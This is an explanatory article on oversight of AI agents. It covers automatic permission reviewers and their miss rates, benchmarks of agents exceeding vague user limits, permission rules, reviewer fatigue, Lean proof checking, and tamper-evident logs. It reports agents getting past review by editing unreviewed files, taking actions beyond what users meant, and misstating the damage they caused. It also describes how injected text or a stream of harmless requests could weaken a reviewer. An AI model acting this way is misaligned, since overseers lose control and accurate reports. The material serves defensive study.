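The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The miss rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer allows, is based on only 52 harmful actions here. About nine misses would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 30%.

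The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the reviewer toward approval. It also removes tool results because they could contain a stranger's instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including both kinds of text made the reviewer worse at catching cases where the agent overstepped. However, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

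In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user wrote "Clean up the PR", the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push, a command that overwrites the project's shared history. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried to correct this by revising the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every revision outweighed the benefits.

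The same question arises with the invoice assistant. Suppose the bookkeeper types "please deal with today's message from Harrow Paper", and the assistant requests `propose_supplier_change` with a new account number. A reviewer of this kind would see the sentence and the call, but not the email. It could not tell whether dealing with the message included changing a bank account or only meant replying. It also could not tell where the account number came from, unless the host passed on the number's label.

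A refusal doesn't end the session. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way, and after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the host prompts the user. In a later test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real sessions. After the test, Anthropic gave the reviewer some facts that the host looks up itself, such as whether an upload's destination is public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

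Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment suggests that few people review actions that carefully when approval prompts are frequent.

### When the request leaves its limits open

The dangerous commands in the tester study were obviously harmful, but often an action is harmful only because it goes further than the user intended. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such cases, AmPermBench, and ran the first independent test of auto mode on it in April. Its 128 requests are for routine maintenance, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files, and are deliberately vague about limits. For example, a request might ask to remove old experiment files from a range of tickets without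 saying whose files, while the answer key permits removing only the user's own.

Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the reviewing model because they were edits to project files. For example, when the usual command for a clean-up was missing, the agent edited the file that recorded the data instead, which had the same effect but wasn't reviewed. Among the actions that did reach the reviewing model, it blocked 29.7% of those that went too far and 31.9% of the legitimate ones, so its decisions on these requests were almost useless for telling the two apart.

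Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they selected ambiguous cases, while Anthropic measured ordinary use. Their result does mean that a miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing how clearly users had stated their wishes.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested that directly in November. They ran the same benchmark on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, whose reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the excessive actions. For 132 of the 143 excessive actions, the rule that made them excessive appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no reviewer could have known it. The researchers then added one sentence to each request, for instance that the agent may delete only files that belong to Alex and to one part of the project,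 and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Those 132 or other excessive actions approved: before → after | Legitimate actions blocked: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The figures cover all 143 excessive actions. The "before" column comes from a repeat of the original decisions. The reviewers were inconsistent across repeats: Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

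Using a stronger model as the reviewer helped much less than the added sentence. Codex and Qwen Code missed at least as many actions with a stronger reviewer. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer at the second stage, and the host treats a missing answer as a block. With Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another test, up from 23.

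Once the limits were explicit, the reviewers also did better when they saw tool results, which Anthropic withholds because injected text in them could mislead the reviewer. A command to cancel a job contains only the job's number, so a reviewer applying the rule that Alex may cancel only Alex's jobs still has to find out whose job it is. In tests that used the same procedure for several models, reviewers missed 60% of unauthorized cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. Yang and colleagues did not test whether injected text in the results could mislead the reviewer. A host could provide the needed information without the full tool results by looking up the job's owner itself and passing on only the name.

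The added sentence also changed the agents' behaviour, and none of the three attempted an excessive action in 384 new runs. But these sentences were complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's answer key, while a busy user would often write ones that were incomplete and incorrect. An agent can also lose a stated limit, as OpenClaw lost its instruction, because the limit is only text in a conversation. If the limit is simple enough, the host should enforce it as a rule.

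### Standing rules that say "ask"

People could instead set a rule in advance for each kind of action. In August, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two others. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions served the tasks the participant had given the assistant, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

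One group approved every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first wrote four rules, for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Each rule could be set to "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
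| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an excessive action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules blocked the least, mainly because 114 of the 140 were set to "ask", which sent the decision back to the participant. Participants approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two excessive actions and no useful ones, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask".

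But "ask" alone can't explain why this group did worse than the people who were asked about everything. If its members had approved excessive actions at the first group's rate of 40%, they would have blocked about as many as that group did. They approved 67%, and the experiment can't show why. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. After correction for multiple comparisons, only this group's difference from the first group was statistically reliable.

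In the second group, the model referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. The participants had no real money or messages at stake, so they may have approved actions they would refuse outside the study. People in all three groups felt equally in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor measure of protection.

Rules like these need software that can identify which tools spend money and which delete things. Yan had a model label tools from their names, descriptions and schemas, and compared its labels with those of three people. On 100 tools it had not seen before, the model's set of labels matched theirs exactly for 69%, and its main label was right for 90%. A simulated "never" rule based on the labels missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses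 only to 11%, because the model's confidence was high for most of its mistakes.

The model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, and for five of them its label for what the tool does changed between runs. The test also used honest descriptions, but a server can supply a false description as easily as a false read-only hint. Yan concludes that such a classifier isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own. The invoice firm doesn't need a classifier, since somebody can label its six operations by hand.

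### How asking more can make review worse

If people read less carefully as prompts accumulate, each unnecessary prompt weakens the next review. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, makes this argument with a simple model of a tired reviewer. The chance that the reviewer stops a harmful request after ℓ requests is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle without tiring. After that, the chance falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%.

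Suppose C is 25 and the assistant makes 100 requests a day, five of them harmful. If the bookkeeper has to review all 100, and the harmful ones are evenly spread, the formula gives these chances:

| Position of the harmful request | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping it | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

On average the bookkeeper stops 2.8 harmful requests and lets 2.2 through. Now suppose a filter sends the bookkeeper only 25 requests, a quarter as many as before, including four of the five harmful ones. The bookkeeper stops all four, so only the one that the filter missed gets through.

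The conclusion depends on how many harmful requests the filter recognises. If it recognised only two of the five, three would get through, and reviewing everything would be better. The conclusion also assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs, but Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of harmful requests at first and 5% after 50 prompts. At those rates, the bookkeeper would stop fewer than one of the five on average, with or without the filter, so reducing the number of prompts may be necessary for good review but is not enough.

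Turan ran the model on 125 coding actions, chosen to be difficult, with a language model as the filter. With a capacity of 25, the best setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action went to the reviewer. Turan notes that this is a simulation whose shape follows from the assumed fatigue. Under the same assumption, an attacker could tire a reviewer with harmless requests before a harmful one arrives, so a firm has another reason to limit how many drafts a stranger's emails can trigger.

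### What practitioners report about their own reviewing

Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026). Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Three quarters checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than others. One interviewee with a deadline three hours away said they would not read anything.

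The researchers therefore warn against software that learns from past approvals. Someone who clicks "allow" 50 times may be tired or in a hurry, and a program that turned those clicks into a standing rule would make any lapse permanent.

Refusals can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. The bookkeeper might reject the draft with Harrow Paper's new account number because it contains a typing error, or because the assistant should not use anything from that email. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the bookkeeper ruled out using the email, the host could block every later draft that relies on it.

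Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, published in November 2026. They asked separately about reviewing code and approving actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference well within the margin of error.

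Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though heavy use could explain part of it, since heavy users could both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Training that only warns staff about the risks may therefore achieve little.

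Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, were less careless in approving four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Both studies rely on self-reports, and neither can show that looking at diffs makes people more careful, since people who are already careful may look at more diffs.

### Fewer decisions, with plans and effects to look at

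The evidence favours asking people for approval less often and giving them requests they can judge. Some decisions need no person. When the host takes the bank account from the register, nobody has to check the account on every payment. Label checks can also reduce the number of human interventions an agent needs, as measured by HITL load. An automatic reviewer can handle much of the remaining work, provided somebody has stated the limits of the task.

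A plan is a good place to state them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers most often interrupted an agent because it had misunderstood the task (65%), while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command. A plan can reveal a misunderstanding before any work starts, whereas a single command often looks reasonable even if it serves the wrong goal. For example, the bookkeeper might approve the plan "draft payments for this week's invoices from registered suppliers, and change no supplier details". The host then has to enforce the plan, because otherwise the bookkeeper's approval doesn't limit what the assistant can do.

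When a person is asked to approve a single action, the prompt should show what will change. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt in which Codex asked a user to approve a chain of shell commands that checked for a file, edited it and searched it, all to replace one word. The prompt also had an option to stop asking about that editing command in future, which would have allowed far more than this edit.

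Zhong and colleagues also tested YoloFS, their file system that holds changes back for review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and needed fewer answers from the user. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user, who could have rejected them, though the test doesn't show that a real user would have. Wu and colleagues list as an open question whether previewing effects leads to better decisions or only to more confidence.

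For Harrow Paper's change of account, the bookkeeper's screen could show the old and new account numbers side by side, the email containing the new number, whether anyone has confirmed it by phone, and the €1,240 payment that would go to the new account next. The approval would apply only to that exact draft.

The firm could also measure its own reviewer, much as Anthropic did. Every few weeks, the owner could add a false draft that the host will never commit to the queue, and record whether the bookkeeper rejects it. The owner would need many such drafts to estimate the miss rate well, because a bookkeeper who misses 26% of false drafts would still catch ten in a row about 5% of the time.

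## Proposals that a program can prove correct

A bookkeeper has to judge each draft in limited time and with incomplete facts, but mathematicians can now accept some proposals without trusting whoever made them. In a proof assistant, which is software for writing mathematics in a formal language, an AI system may find a proof by any method. A small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects the finished proof, so a wrong proof wastes only the time it took to compute. The kernel applies the same rules however many proofs it has checked, whereas Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew.

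### A proof in three lines

OpenAI and Anthropic both used a proof assistant called Lean for their mathematical results in 2026. A small Lean theorem about the firm's books might look like this:

```lean
theorem still_balanced (d c x : Nat) (h : d = c) :
    d + x = c + x := by
  rw [h]
```

Here `d` is the total of all debits in cents, `c` is the total of all credits, and `x` is the amount of a new booking, which is added to both totals. The first line also introduces the assumption `h` that the books balance beforehand. The second line states the goal, that they still balance afterwards. The third line is the step that a model might propose, which uses `h` to replace `d` with `c`. The goal then becomes `c + x = c + x`, which Lean proves automatically because both sides are the same.

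The command `rw` is a tactic, a program that helps to build proofs. The kernel doesn't rely on it. It checks the full proof that the tactic produces, which in slightly simplified form is

`congrArg (fun n => n + x) h`

`congrArg` is the basic theorem that applying the same function to two equal things gives equal results. The function here adds `x`, and `h` establishes that `d = c`, so the expression proves `d + x = c + x`. The kernel works this out from the expression and accepts the proof because it matches the stated goal. If the goal had been `d + x = c + y`, the same step would have left `c + x = c + y` unproved, and Lean would have reported an error. In a longer proof, a model can use such errors and the list of remaining goals to choose its next step, much as an agent uses the results of tool calls.

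### What people still have to trust

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious. A Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean builds it, so a malicious file could tamper with the computer or change how Lean interprets the theorem. For such proofs, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. Comparator then builds the proposed proof in a sandbox, exports it, runs it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and checks that it proves exactly that statement.

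The proposer therefore cannot control what counts as success. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation for a commercial checking service, describes the same separation, with the statement and the proof as separate inputs.

Even with comparator, people have to trust that Lean's logic is consistent, that the kernel implements it correctly, and that comparator and its sandbox work. These stay the same from one proof to the next, and many people use and inspect them, so accepting a new proof doesn't require trusting anything new.

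They also have to trust the axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. Roughly, they state that two propositions are equal if each implies the other, that related objects become equal when a definition groups them together, and that one can choose an element from any collection that isn't empty. A file can declare others, and The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that a false axiom undermines every proof built on it. Lean also includes `sorryAx`, an axiom that can prove anything and serves as a placeholder for unfinished work. A command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so checking them takes seconds.

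The last thing to trust is the match between the formal statement and what people meant by it, and no kernel can check that.

### A true theorem that says too little

Suppose the firm wants a proof that a payment can never overdraw its account, and a model returns this:

```lean
theorem never_overdrawn (balance amount : Nat) :
    0 ≤ balance - amount := by
  exact Nat.zero_le _
```

The kernel accepts it, and the theorem uses no suspicious axioms. But `Nat` has no negative numbers, so Lean defines 1000 − 1240 as 0. The theorem states only that a natural number is at least zero, which is true for every payment, including one that exceeds the balance. The firm meant `amount ≤ balance`, which nobody can prove for arbitrary amounts because it is false for a balance of €1,000 and an invoice of €1,240.

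An assumption that can never hold has a similar effect, because anything can be proved from it. The Cedar rule that required a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member contained the same mistake.

This can happen without anyone cheating. A model that tries thousands of formulations of a statement until it can prove one will tend to find the easy ones, so a person should settle the statement before the search begins. Reading statements is much less work than reading proofs. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an account by the company noze of OpenAI's August 2026 release, notes that a reader could check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

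Writing a faithful statement can still take a lot of work. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the example of a classic theorem about randomised algorithms. The theorem's proof relies on the fact that a computer can quickly combine some strings of bits and take the logical "or" of the results. This is so obvious that an earlier post on the proof left it out, but stating and proving it for a formally defined computer is very complicated.

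### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that computer scientists had used for decades to show that other problems are hard. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z". There are 2ⁿ combinations to try, and the hypothesis states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn).

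OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the refutation on 26 October. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the algorithm's running time. Apart from a factor that matters little, it is 2 to the power of at most a constant times

n · log log n / √(log n).

The proof that Lean checked has a slightly weaker bound. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, its exponent contains (log log n)² in place of log log n. Either version refutes the hypothesis, because in both the number that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows and eventually falls below any c. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant left out, it takes these values:

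| Number of variables n | Multiplier in the paper | Multiplier in the Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(2¹⁶) | 1/16 | 1 |
| 2^(2³²) | 1/2,048 | 1/64 |

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that even the better version of the algorithm tries every combination on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. Szeider also read the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound. So the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false, but the algorithm that refutes it won't speed up any real calculation. If a firm bought scheduling software because it expected the theorem to make it faster, the kernel's check of the proof could not catch that mistake.

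Anthropic's model found a refutation independently. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model produced the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output. The result has also been checked in Lean. The paper's page lists human understanding of the text as "some parts", so a proof can be certain before anybody fully understands it. OpenAI calls its manuscripts a form of "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Impagliazzo and Paturi are among the researchers who will work on this one, and other computer scientists posted simpler proofs within days.

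### An exotic four-dimensional sphere

On 4 December, OpenAI's internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a counterexample. The conjecture held that any smooth space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. The four-dimensional sphere is the analogue of a ball's surface, except that a small patch of it needs four coordinates instead of two. Two spaces have the same topology if a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches their points. They have the same smooth structure if such a map and its inverse can also be differentiated any number of times.

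The formal statement is short enough to write out in words. It denies that every smooth four-dimensional space M satisfies

M is equivalent to S⁴ up to continuous deformation ⇒ M is smoothly equivalent to S⁴.

OpenAI adapted this statement from Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) compared it with the usual conjecture. In a disproof, the danger is a definition that is too broad, because an object that no topologist would call a space of this kind could then serve as an easy counterexample. The statement excludes one family of such objects by requiring that any two distinct points have disjoint neighbourhoods. For the theorem about 3-SAT, the corresponding danger would be a definition of a computer that lets it do an enormous amount of work in one step.

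The proof and its supporting files total 327,902 lines of Lean. Go Check Yourself searched them for placeholders and extra axioms and found none. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) cites a public build in which the kernel accepted the proof with only the standard axioms. Nobody would need to read those lines to accept the result, but someone does have to read the definitions the statement uses.

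Lean checked that one such sphere exists. OpenAI's six papers also argue, among other things, that there are infinitely many, but GeekRadar notes that the formal theorem doesn't include this. The papers reach the main result in two ways, and the Lean proof follows only one. The other uses a tool that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to develop. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, jokes that this second route may be nonsense without a Lean proof, and invites readers to use their AIs to help write one from a shared plan. Strangers' AI systems can safely contribute proofs to such a project because the kernel will check them. Morrison asks mathematicians to correct the plan itself.

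### From theorems to actions

A kernel can reject a bad proof because mathematics defines everything the proof is about. A payment affects a bank, a supplier and perhaps a thief, and nobody has defined those completely. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a way to fill the gap in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their design has three parts:

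- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to audit, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

Where certainty is out of reach, the verifier may prove a bound on the risk instead. If W is the world model, φ the specification and ε the risk that people are willing to accept, the claim to prove is

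P(φ holds in W when the system acts) ≥ 1 − ε.

Suppose the firm has €9,000 in its account on Monday and must pay €6,000 in wages on Friday. The specification is that the balance never falls below zero that week. The assistant proposes payments of €2,800, and the verifier proves that €200 will remain. But the world model leaves out the rent, a direct debit of €1,500 on Thursday. The proof is valid, but the account is €1,300 short on Friday.

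The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into this approach through a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA planned to build tools for writing world models and specifications, train AI systems to use them, and test the two together in areas such as electricity grids. It has since dropped its plan to fund a separate organisation for the AI training and shifted the programme towards the tools. The results of late 2026 make this shift look sensible, because the large laboratories' models can already write very long formal proofs, and good statements for them to prove are scarcer.

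### Shields

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, has a smaller version of the same idea. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues put a program called a shield between the agent and its environment. The shield can give the agent only safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. The agent doesn't need to understand safety, even early in training when its actions are almost random.

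A shield has to check further ahead than the next moment. Suppose an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre tank. Up to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and once opened it stays open for at least three seconds. If the agent opens it at 96 litres, the tank holds at most 98 litres a second later but may hold 102 before the valve can close. The shield therefore has to prevent the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 94 litres.

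In general, let S be the set of safe states and next(s, a) the set of states that could follow if the agent takes action a in state s. The software first computes K, the largest part of S in which the agent always has some action that is certain to keep it inside K. The shield then allows an action only if

next(s, a) ⊆ K.

The shield is a monitor that can edit a run, like those Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied, but it also has a world model, the function `next`. If that model is wrong and the pipe can deliver three litres a second, the tank may overflow even though the shield works correctly.

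The action a shield substitutes can also be unwelcome. If the assistant could pay bills directly, a shield might postpone a supplier's payment until Monday to keep enough in the account for Friday's wages. The specification covers only the balance, so the shield would do this even if the supplier then charged a late fee. A better replacement for the firm is usually a draft payment held for the bookkeeper.

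### Where a model of the world is good enough

Andrew Dickson objected to the larger hopes for this approach in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as its underlying model and measurements are accurate. For something like the human body, neither is nearly accurate enough. Harm is also hard to specify. A rule that an AI system must not help anyone make a dangerous pathogen would need a formal definition of "dangerous" that covers organisms nobody has seen.

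Supporters can reply that many useful systems operate in much narrower worlds, where people can write down both the model and the specification. Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a processor, are a good test of that reply. Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, a compiler for the language C, with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original. In 2011, Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and several ordinary compilers on huge numbers of random programs. They found hundreds of bugs in the ordinary compilers, including wrong translations in the parts that rearrange code to make it faster, but no such errors in the parts of CompCert that the proof covered. The errors they found in CompCert came from outside the proof. In one case, the proof's model of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction.

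I think a firm's auditor should expect that proof can remove whole classes of error from the software around an agent's model, but that the remaining errors will collect at that software's boundaries.

AWS engineers wrote a model of Cedar's decision procedure in Lean and proved, for example, that a matching forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. Customers run separate code written in another language, so AWS compares that code's decisions with the model's on millions of random requests. The theorem about LLMbda, the language for agents that Garby, Gordon and Sands designed, likewise covers the software that handles a language model's output but not the language model itself.

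The invoice assistant's host is small enough for the same treatment.

| Statement | Can the firm prove it? | What the proof would rely on |
|---|---|---|
| After every booking, debits equal credits | yes | the code that makes bookings |
| Accepted drafts never exceed €10,000 a day | yes | the monitor's code and a correct clock |
| Every payment order names the account in the register | yes | the host's code and the database |
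| Harrow Paper's new account belongs to Harrow Paper | no | |
| This supplier is genuine | no | |

The first statement is `still_balanced`, applied to each booking. It also holds for a booking that pays a thief, since the thief's invoice adds the same amount to both sides. For the last two statements, the firm could prove at most that if the account number the bookkeeper endorsed belongs to Harrow Paper, then the €1,240 goes to Harrow Paper. The kernel can check every step of that proof, but the bookkeeper still has to confirm by phone that the account belongs to Harrow Paper.

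## Records of what the system asked for and did

Suppose Harrow Paper calls in April to say it never received the €1,240. The supplier register shows only the current bank account, and the bookkeeper no longer remembers whether the payment or the change of account came first. Asking the assistant would not settle the matter, because Zhong and colleagues found that agents often ignore or misstate the damage they have done.

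The host is a better source because every request passes through it. When it decides on a call, it already has the arguments, labels, matching rule and result, so it only has to record them. But it can record only what reaches it. Errico compares four places where software can intercept an agent's actions, and each leaves a different gap in the record.

| Where the software sits | What it can record | What it misses |
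|---|---|---|
| between the agent and its tools | every structured call with its arguments | shell commands and direct database connections |
| inside the agent's own program | calls, the user's request and the conversation | tools that a programmer forgot to connect to it |
| in the operating system | every access to files and the network | what an access means, such as "send an email" |
| on the provider's servers | whatever the provider passes on | everything else |

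### The entry for a refused change

A useful entry holds the request and its arguments, the sources in the conversation, the rule that decided the matter, the approver if there was one, the result, and the version of the state before and after. When the host refused to draft Harrow Paper's new account number because it came from an unconfirmed email, it could have written this:

```json
{
  "entry": 5121,
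  "time": "18 March, 10:42:07",
  "user": "bookkeeper",
  "agent": "invoice assistant, session 88",
  "request": "propose_supplier_change",
  "arguments": {
    "supplier": "Harrow Paper",
    "field": "bank_account",
    "new_value": "...9026"
  },
  "sources": {
    "bookkeeper's request": "trusted",
    "yes-or-no answer about email 3391": "untrusted",
    "new_value, from email 3391": "untrusted"
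  },
  "rule": "a new account number must be trusted",
  "decision": "refused",
  "approver": null,
  "result": "no draft stored",
  "version_before": 17,
  "version_after": 17
}
```

A log that recorded only successful changes would omit this attempt, although a refused request may be the first sign that a thief is writing to the firm. Four more entries record the rest of what happened.

| Entry | Event | Who | Version of Harrow Paper's entry |
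|---|---|---|---|
| 5122 | confirms the account number after a phone call | bookkeeper | 17 |
| 5123 | requests the change again; the host stores draft D-204 | assistant | 17 |
| 5130 | approves D-204 | bookkeeper | 17 |
| 5131 | commits D-204 | host | 17 → 18 |

If the entry for the €1,240 payment lists version 17, the money went to the old account. If it lists version 18, the firm should find out who the bookkeeper spoke to on the phone.

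Errico's specification requires a signed receipt with similar contents for every action, including refused ones. The receipt identifies the person, the service account and the agent, and records the permissions each had at the time, because current permissions may not explain an earlier decision. Anyone with the host's public key can check the signature without contacting the host.

The log should also keep the text of email 3391, or at least a digest of it. A digest takes up little space and can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but it can't restore a deleted email. Storing full texts gathers bank details and letters about wages in one file, so the firm has to restrict who may read the log.

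### A hash chain in three steps

Someone who can edit the log can hide a theft. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. H is the function that computes a digest, and e₁, e₂ and so on are the log entries.

1. The host computes the digest of the first entry, h₁ = H(e₁).
2. For every later entry, it computes a digest of that entry together with the previous digest, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).
3. An auditor recomputes all the digests from the stored entries and compares the last one with a copy kept somewhere else, for instance by the firm's accountant.

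If someone alters entry 40 out of 100, the digest h₄₀ and every digest after it change. The separate copy matters because someone who controls the whole file could recompute those 61 digests and make the file consistent again.

In *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a log of this kind in October. The log recorded simulated worlds in which scripted characters move around, queue and use objects. The researchers deleted, duplicated, swapped and altered records, or cut off the end of the log, in 1,332 ways. When their software had a separate copy of the final record, it rejected every damaged log. Without the copy, it accepted all 144 logs that had only been cut short, because the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain. It also accepted all 12 logs in which the researchers had altered some information and then recomputed the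 digests.

A chain with a separate copy of its end shows that nobody altered the entries after the auditor's copy was made. It doesn't show that the entries were true when the host wrote them, or that the host recorded everything it did. Signatures don't establish either, because whoever controls the host can sign a false receipt or leave one out.

Other people's records help more. For example, the firm can find payments missing from the log by comparing it with its bank statement. Version numbers provide a similar check within the firm. If Harrow Paper's entry is at version 19 and the log contains only the change from 17 to 18, an entry is missing.

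### A proof that every decision has one entry

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design whose structure guarantees a complete log. Agents may only propose changes, and a single component decides on them. Sterling calls this component a meta-agent, but it is ordinary code that works through a list of rules.

Sterling developed the design for billing drug tests to a public health programme in Arizona. A patient who has gone more than 90 days without a positive test may have three detailed laboratory tests in 90 days, while a patient in the first 30 days may have one every seven days. Suppose a patient in the first group has a laboratory test on 23 March, and a quick test detects opioids on 26 March. The count of days restarts and the seven-day limit applies, so the programme won't pay for a second laboratory test that day. A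 billing agent with the old count would treat the test as covered. The deciding component has current data from all the agents, so it can refuse the agent's proposal to bill for the test and record the rule the proposal would have broken.

The theorem about the log, published in June, covers every possible run, whatever the models write. If Lⱼ is the log after step j, then

- Lⱼ₊₁ is Lⱼ plus exactly one entry, if the step decides on a proposal;
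- Lⱼ₊₁ = Lⱼ, if it does anything else.

Entries in the record never change once written. An entry for an approval contains the action and the time. If the component refuses a proposal or refers it to a person, the entry also includes the rule that led to that decision.

Sterling proves this by going through the rules of a small formal language. Only approving, refusing and referring change the log, and each adds one entry. The result therefore follows closely from how Sterling defined the language, and is most useful as a description of what a programmer has to build. In a real host, changing the register and writing the log are two operations, and a crash between them could leave a change without an entry, so the host has to put both into one database transaction. It can't include the bank in that transaction, which is one reason to record a payment order before sending it.

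The guarantee also assumes that the host faithfully records facts from outside, so a false bank statement would enter the log as a fact. A badly chosen rule is enforced and logged like any other. A person may override the rules, but the override is also logged, and the proof assumes that all other activity stops until the person has decided. A language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs. Sterling found errors in earlier versions and considers the final ones correct.

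### Replaying a run

A complete record also lets the firm repeat a run to find out where it went wrong. Suppose the host wrongly refuses the assistant's fourth draft of the day, for €900, for exceeding the daily limit of €10,000. The first three drafts were for €2,800, €1,240 and €3,100, a total of €7,140, so the fourth would bring the day's total to only €8,040.

A programmer loads a copy of the state saved that morning and runs the recorded requests against it one at a time. After the first request, `total_today` is €5,600 instead of €2,800. The connection had dropped, the assistant had sent the request twice, and the host had stored one draft but counted two. The programmer corrects the code and runs the same requests again, and the fourth draft now goes through. The programmer does all this without running the model, because the log already contains its requests.

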